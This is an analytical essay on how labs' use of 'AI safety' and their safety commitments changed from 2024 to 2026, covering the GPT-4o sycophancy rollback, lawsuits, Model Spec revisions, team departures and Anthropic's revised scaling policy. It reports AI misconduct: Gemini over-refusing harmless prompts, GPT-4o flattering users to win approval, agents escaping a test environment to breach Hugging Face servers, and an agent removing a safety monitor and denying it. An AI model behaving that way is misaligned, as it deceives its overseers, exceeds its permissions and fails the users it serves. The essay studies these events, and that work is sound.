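In February 2024 Google withdrew the Gemini chatbot's ability to draw people, three weeks after launching it. Users had discovered that it drew German soldiers of the Nazi era as Black and Asian. It also refused some ordinary requests. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. He said the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Over time, he added, the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

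Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature. Raghavan added that hallucinations were a known problem with all language models and recommended Google Search for news. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was harsher in a note to staff, calling it "completely unacceptable" that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024). He promised structural changes, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Labs also use red-teaming to look for dangerous capabilities, and Google now planned to use it on a problem of taste, politics and historical accuracy.

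Raghavan called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong" and did not describe them as a safety failure. But they resulted from Google's precautions against violent images, sexual images, depictions of real people and results that showed people of only one ethnicity. People who already suspected that "AI safety" was a euphemism for a political programme could now cite the pictures as an example.

### The flattering update

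On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI wrote that besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

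The flattery came from the last stage of training, in which OpenAI scores the model's responses using reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and user approval. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone.

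OpenAI's review did not catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' unease. Those results were poor evidence about sycophancy, because a model can do well in an A/B test of whether people like it by flattering them.

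OpenAI's Model Spec also already prohibited sycophancy, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes. The paper, which examines whether models follow their developers' published rules, uses the update as an example of how far they can stray. In February 2023, OpenAI had warned that extreme customisation could produce sycophantic AI, but this update produced it by changing the default personality for all users.

OpenAI's description of the problem changed within days. In its first, short explanation, it treated the episode mainly as a flaw in ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised better training and a choice of personalities. In a longer account on 2 May, it wrote that such behaviour could raise "safety concerns", including mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm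 by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health, and tested its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. From then on, hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality could also block a release, even if the A/B test results were good and the only evidence against the model was a tester's judgement.

OpenAI attributed the change to mass use. It said more people were asking ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" than a year earlier, and that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. Labs rarely widen their idea of safety so openly and explain why.

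### Teenagers, distress and the courts

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death. Fortune's (2025) report on the suit described an experiment by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds, asked ChatGPT about getting drunk and hiding eating disorders, and got it to write suicide letters with little prompting. Fortune also covered a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, but the study used only single questions, so it could not show what happens over the long conversations that young people have with a chatbot they treat as a companion.

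Seven more suits followed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs claimed ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. If that is right, a lab cannot solve the problem by identifying and protecting a vulnerable group. In March 2026 a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft over delusions that she blamed on prolonged use of ChatGPT, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

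State governments joined in December 2025, when 42 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies to demand stronger safeguards and more testing. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the recipients, so the problem was no longer limited to OpenAI. A document from the Iowa Attorney General attributes harm to children, old people and people with no known vulnerability to "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Sycophancy, a term alignment researchers had used for a flaw in training, was now the subject of a legal complaint.

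In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the company had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside and "put children at great risk", PBS reported. On 14 October, eight more states sued, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They relied on consumer protection law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

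The eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, complained that ChatGPT went along with people too easily. In 2023, conservatives had complained that it refused too much.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked. It said that no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". By June 2026 it had introduced tools for parents, software that estimates whether a user is a minor, and a ban on advertising aimed at children, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). ChatGPT also directed people in difficulty to outside help and to contacts they trusted. In August OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits and parental controls.

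The suits are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT causes such harm. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will be in crisis for other reasons, and it is hard to know what would have happened to them without a chatbot. But OpenAI had foreseen the alleged conduct. Its 2024 draft of the Model Spec included rules that a model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and that it should help distressed users feel heard and point them to support. As with flattery, the company's rule was sensible, and the question is whether its product followed it.

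Besides a safer chatbot, some of the states wanted courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions both hacking by AI agents and harm to children. For these officials, at least, the same lawsuit could cover a chatbot that misleads a teenager and an AI system that escapes control.

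### What the Model Spec puts first

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times, and the changes show how its priorities for model behaviour developed. The 2024 draft listed assisting the developer and the user first, followed by benefiting humanity and reflecting well on OpenAI. It compared the model to a talented employee and the user to a manager whose final decisions the model should respect.

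None of the draft's ten default behaviours was about flattery, but one was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal model mentions the scientific consensus once, then gives way, saying that everyone is entitled to their beliefs. OpenAI asked for comments on this rule because it was unsure how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation. That doubt was justified, because a model that drops the facts when a user pushes back is already partway to telling people what they want to hear.

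In February 2025 OpenAI emphasised customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) set out the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model was not causing significant harm. Models were still not allowed to give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but OpenAI encouraged them to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. It also wanted them to give critical feedback when appropriate, which users had asked for, but ten weeks later it released the update that flattered users.

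The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* begins with the company's aims, starting with the release of models that "empower developers and users". It then sets out red lines, calling human safety and human rights "paramount" and ruling out help with weapons of mass destruction, child abuse and mass surveillance. It also says that humanity should control how AI is used.

In that version, OpenAI sorted the risks of its models into three kinds: misaligned goals, errors in carrying out a task, and harm from following a harmful instruction. Its example of a misaligned goal is a model that deletes all the user's files when told to "clean up my desktop." A superintelligence that takes over resources people need to live would do far more harm, but in both cases the system pursues something its user did not intend.

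OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the Spec fits with the company's other policies. The Preparedness Framework deals with dangerous capabilities, while the Spec deals with how models should behave across ordinary requests. By then the Spec had a section of extra protections for users under 18 and a commitment not to train models to keep people online when it did not benefit them. OpenAI had listed benefiting humanity among the model's own objectives in 2024, but it now wrote that this was the company's goal and not one it wanted models to pursue by themselves. It thought a model that decided for itself what was good for society would give OpenAI too much power over moral questions.

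On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and put "faithfulness to human intent" first. The others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as defining faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not address. It dropped most of its rules on style. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

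In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who worries a great deal about AGI, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy. Mowshowitz welcomed a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had studied the off-switch problem in 2017 in a toy simulation of a warehouse with a few squares, and nine years later it was covered in the rules for a consumer product. Mowshowitz was less happy that OpenAI had removed a section telling the model to love humanity and had described such cuts as "style".

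The new Spec also connects flattery to alignment. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most, in cases they did not anticipate. OpenAI also objects to a model that privately decides what people really want, because it replaces their judgement with its own. Instead, OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked, such as that they will probably regret sending an angry email, and then let the user decide.

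### The dispute over the word

Some writers on AGI safety thought that their term, "AI safety", had come to mean content rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned for years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and people in his circle had used the term for the effort to prevent that. After labs began using it for a chatbot's refusal to print a slur, the circle adopted "notkilleveryoneism". The word is useful partly because it is ugly, which makes companies unlikely to apply it to product features such as parental controls.

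Their complaint is partly practical. If a lab reports that its new model is much less likely to answer forbidden requests, the public may think that AI is becoming safer in general, even though that figure is almost no evidence of whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Money and staff can go to the problems that produce headlines, which also worried some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. People who know "safety" only as the reason a chatbot refused their request for a joke may not listen when someone uses the word to warn about extinction.

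OpenAI's latest list of risks gave these critics more to object to. According to Mowshowitz, it merged misaligned goals and execution errors into a single category of failures that originate with the model. He was right to want them kept apart, because better knowledge helps a model that gets a medicine dose wrong but makes a model that pursues the wrong goal more dangerous.

Others hold that flattery and deception in products are early forms of the alignment problem. Anthropic said in 2023 that sycophancy might be one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, sometimes by exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. That definition would apply just as well to an AI system that wrote convincing but worthless safety studies because its supervisors could not tell the difference.

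The GPT-4o case supports much of this argument. In August 2022 OpenAI warned that a model trained on human ratings might learn to produce whatever pleases its raters, and in April 2025 it released a model that had learned to do this. The company wanted answers that were good for people but rewarded answers that people liked, so the model learned to please users at the expense of what was good for them. Its behavior broke a written rule, but it passed the automated tests, and users in the trial liked it. Alignment researchers expect the same sequence with more powerful systems.

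But this case was easier to handle than a dangerous one would be. The flattery was obvious, and OpenAI decided to act within about two days. The model did not hide its behavior or resist being replaced, and OpenAI still had an older version to go back to. The rollback does not answer Soares's objection that humanity might get only one chance with a far stronger system. A test for sycophancy might also miss a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test. Constantin also mentions an incident closer to what Yudkowsky's circle fears. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

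The complaint that product concerns have taken over the word "safety" is therefore stronger against some uses of the word than others. Content rules limit what a company gives people who ask for it, and parental controls limit what it gives people who are too young. These limits may be good policy, but they would be needed even if every model did exactly what its makers intended. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, was something OpenAI had told the model not to do. Before OpenAI made sycophancy a reason to block a release, a model could pass its safety tests while failing in exactly the way the company had predicted in 2022. The change brought those tests closer to the alignment problem.

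## Did the labs' teams and commitments change along with their words?

The labs' teams and commitments did change, but not in step with their words. OpenAI used some of its starkest language about superintelligence in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It dissolved the team ten months later. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to hold back any model it could not make safe enough, and dropped the promise in February 2026. Over the same years, though, the labs published more detailed accounts of catastrophic risk and kept hiring people to study it.

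### OpenAI's safety teams

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its power to dismiss the chief executive was meant to protect the mission if it conflicted with profit. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter asking for Altman back, and he returned within days. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The board never said it had acted over a danger from AI, so the crisis is weak evidence of a quarrel about safety. But it showed that the board could not overrule the chief executive without the staff's consent.

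Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, just after the company launched GPT-4o. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI gave itself four years to deliver the computing power it had promised the team, so it could fall short in the first year and still say that the rest was coming. The promise was for a fifth of the 2023 supply, which would have become a much smaller part of the total by the end because labs keep adding computing power. The team reportedly received less than that fifth.

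Within two weeks of closing the team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of directors and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman was a member, although Leike had complained about the company's leadership. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August, became its chair.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Those who left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated their departures: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

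This is one outside critic's estimate, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models. If it is roughly right, though, the group's share of the staff fell even faster than its size, because OpenAI more than doubled its workforce between the board crisis and October 2024. Not everyone who left OpenAI left the field, since Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. The prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the talk of AI as a threat to humanity was overblown, and on their view a lab that moved people from AGI safety to present-day products would be correcting a mistake.

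Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons for leaving that October, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. If both men are right, OpenAI's public statements from 2024 may understate how worried its own researchers were. Silence from people who left earlier is also hard to interpret, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and they risked losing their shares if they refused.

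Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team when he left. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and other staff and projects went elsewhere, including to a new Mission Alignment team that was supposed to explain the company's purpose to its staff and the public. OpenAI disbanded that team too in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at Anthropic as well as OpenAI resigned publicly that month.

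### What a dissolved team proves

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes OpenAI as fitting a pattern familiar from Meta and Google. A company sets up an idealistic team and backs it for a while. Then executives lose interest and cut its funding, some members complain in public, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation, announcing that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

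Sometimes that announcement is partly true. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the people who remained after Superalignment had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Spreading alignment researchers around a company can also be reasonable. The flattering version of GPT-4o was an alignment failure in a consumer product, and a researcher working with the product team might have been better placed to stop it than one planning for superintelligence. So the end of a team does not prove that its research ended or that the company stopped believing in the risk.

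But a team has a leader who can ask for computers and staff, and complain when they do not arrive. Researchers scattered among product groups have to fit long-term work around launch deadlines. The closure of Superalignment is some evidence that OpenAI had lowered the priority of that work. Its failure to deliver the computing power it had promised the team is better evidence, because its products needed the same chips and the company had to choose between the two.

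The same caution applies to a team that still exists. For ten months OpenAI could point to Superalignment as proof that it took AGI safety seriously, while the team was reportedly short of computing power. To judge a lab's priorities properly, one would want to know how much computing power and how many people it devotes to AGI safety, and how often safety objections have delayed a launch, but labs rarely publish these figures.

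### The firings of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

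OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what each of them had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

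Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that the company was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. He said a manager had told him, though not in writing, that OpenAI was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over monitorability, which is how far people can check a model's behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out. He said board members and senior executives had known about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

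Wang's case had less to do with outside safety groups. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and, by her account, asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

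OpenAI may have enforced a real rule about confidential information, and the researchers may still have believed in good faith that their jobs required what they did. Because OpenAI has withheld the details, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have treated a salesperson who shared similar material the same way. In either case, the researchers' complaint about the effect on their former colleagues holds, because employees who do not know what they are allowed to share will probably say less to an outside auditor.

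The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's public promise two months earlier to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

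### "Safely" in the mission statement

As a non-profit, OpenAI had to describe its mission each year on a US tax form. The versions that Gioino collected changed as follows.

| Tax year | Change in the wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for profit, help the world build "safe AI technology", and share plans openly |
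| 2018 | OpenAI drops the sentence about sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | It now aims to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself, and to "responsibly deploy" safe AI |
| 2022 | It adds "safely": AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | It cuts the text to one aim: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

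Gioino writes that "safely" was in every filing before the last one, but in the texts she prints it appears only in those for 2022 and 2023. Organisations file the form after the year ends, so OpenAI probably added the word after ChatGPT's release and kept it for two years. The deletion became public in November 2025, when the form for 2024 came out. Even so, OpenAI removed more than that word, because every earlier version had at least mentioned "safe AI" and the new one does not refer to safety at all.

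When OpenAI announced its restructuring as a for-profit company, it wrote that it had rephrased its mission and that the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is plausible, since the new wording is almost the same as the mission statement in its 2018 Charter, and that statement never included "safely". OpenAI also continued to write about safety elsewhere. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the edit, argued that if the mission does not mention safety, it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety.

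The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That deletion may matter more because it matched a change in the organisation, after which the non-profit held only 26% of the company and investors could own shares without a cap on their profits.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework from any lab. If a model became able, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter AI Safety Level, its term for a set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections, which implied that it would stop if it could not build them in time.

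The policy worked as Anthropic intended in one important case. In May 2025 the company activated the policy's third level for the first time, with filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons and the answers to them. Anthropic (2026) says the policy made it develop these filters.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February that year, dropped the implied promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections but moved the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals.

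Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, no single company could provide some of the protections it would need next. Anthropic also argued that if one careful lab stopped, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

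Competitors were always likely to be moving ahead quickly. A promise to stop is easy to keep when nobody else is racing, so the value of Anthropic's promise lay in the case where stopping would hurt the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, pointed to a further loss. A lab that paused would send a very credible signal that it took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high, then explains why it is releasing the model anyway, would not have the same effect. In 2023 the company had said that its job in the worst case would be to "sound the alarm".

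Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, nevertheless came round to the new version after disliking it at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also found that the old policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version onwards it let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be so expensive. They preferred a weaker promise that Anthropic might keep to a stronger one that it would probably break.

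On that reading, the revision brought Anthropic's words closer to what it would have done anyway and did not make its conduct much worse. The people with the most reason to feel misled were those who had believed its earlier statements. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had failed to correct those people.

Anthropic retained a promise to delay if it has a clear lead in building a model that could do the work of large, first-rate research teams, or if all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had made almost the opposite offer, to stop if somebody else was ahead. Neither company has promised to stop in a close race against careless rivals, the situation both said they feared. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy four more times.

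The other two leading labs had already qualified their promises. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, and OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that April. Both reserved the right to relax protections if a rival went ahead without them, though OpenAI promised to announce it if it did. Google DeepMind also made some of its measures conditional on other labs adopting them. OpenAI removed persuasion, the first danger on Mądry's list in 2023, from its framework and left it to other policies.

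### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades, and its scorecard includes these results.

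| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Since the previous winter, OpenAI had slipped from a C+ and xAI from a D, while Meta had improved slightly. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, which the reviewers called a "moving goalpost". The institute also judged that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behavior or what they wanted from legislators.

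The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the survey, which may have hurt their grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt. The reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, so small differences between companies' grades mean little.

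However, the finding about pledges depends little on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The gap between the grades for current harms and existential safety is harder to interpret. Each of the three leading labs scored better on harms from products already in use, which fits the idea that their attention had moved there. But the gap could also reflect the difficulty of the problems. Labs already have methods for filtering dangerous answers, while nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence, so even a lab that put all its effort into that problem might get a poor grade.

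### What grew

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no equivalent at any other lab. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. A framework that a company can rewrite at will is a weak constraint, and the Index's reviewers complained that many frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Even so, outsiders in 2026 could look up which dangers a lab said it tested for and object when it changed the list, which they couldn't have done when ChatGPT came out.

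The labs' reports on individual models also grew. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, runs to about 40 pages, and the one for Claude 4 three months later to about 120. Length is a crude measure, since more capable models need more testing and an awkward result is easier to miss in a long report. The Risk Reports that Anthropic began in 2026 are a more substantial addition. In them, the company must judge the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead. Anthropic mostly reviews its own work, since outside review is compulsory only in limited circumstances. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found more safety tests and company policies across the wider field, but not enough to keep pace with the spread of AI.

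Alignment research continued at OpenAI after Superalignment, and some of the best evidence is the work of people the company fired. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni tested models for misalignment. Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why its newest models had become harder to monitor. A company that had lost interest in AGI safety would be unlikely to employ people to do this work.

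The labs' safety teams had less power than their job descriptions might suggest. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders can override it, and the Index called on OpenAI to remove that power. The Index could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of its executives.

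## How did politics in Washington change what labs said about risk?

One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause was that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. The American government had also changed direction after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His officials talked less about AI escaping control than about regulation slowing American companies and chatbots spreading left-wing views. The labs wanted a lot from these officials, including quicker permits for data centres, more electricity and federal contracts.

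### The word "safety" falls out of favour

Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit, according to R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* that he also promised American AI would be "free from ideological bias". More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration that called for safe and trustworthy AI, among other things, but the United States did not.

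Vance added the caveat that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Altman, who was also in Paris, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", though he said the decision was theirs.

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change". In a written statement to the UK Parliament, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he said the new name better described what the team had always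 done, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name but kept the work closest to AGI safety, and ruled out work on bias. Yudkowsky's circle had wanted roughly this separation when it complained that "safety" had come to mean content rules. Anthropic signed a partnership with the British government at the same time. Amodei's wording in the announcement matched the institute's new name. He said the company would keep working with the institute "to ensure secure deployment".

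The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security". The centre would be the industry's main contact in government and would help to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. It would still test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The department's list of tasks does not mention models that act against their makers' intentions, the danger Kyle had raised with Parliament.

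### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Two years earlier he had told senators that regulation of AI was "essential". He had suggested that the government license or register the most capable models, and wanted companies to test them before release and publish the results. According to the analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman also said in 2023 that an agency should be able to "take that license away".

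Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The question was loaded, since hardly anybody would defend a heavy-handed process. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not mention in his answer that he had once suggested one. He talked instead about rules that might keep American companies from getting the data, chips and buildings they needed.

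Altman still supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid it "could go too far". He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk. When asked whether NIST, the federal standards agency, needed to set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

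Altman (2025) still discussed AGI in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, and that its full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe". He gave safety one short paragraph and devoted much of the rest to American infrastructure, including Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and to the need for an "American-led version of AI" to prevail over an authoritarian one.

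In 2023 he had promised to help maintain American leadership and had asked that developers keep "democratic values in mind", but only in two sentences of a passage on regulation. In 2025 these themes were his main argument.

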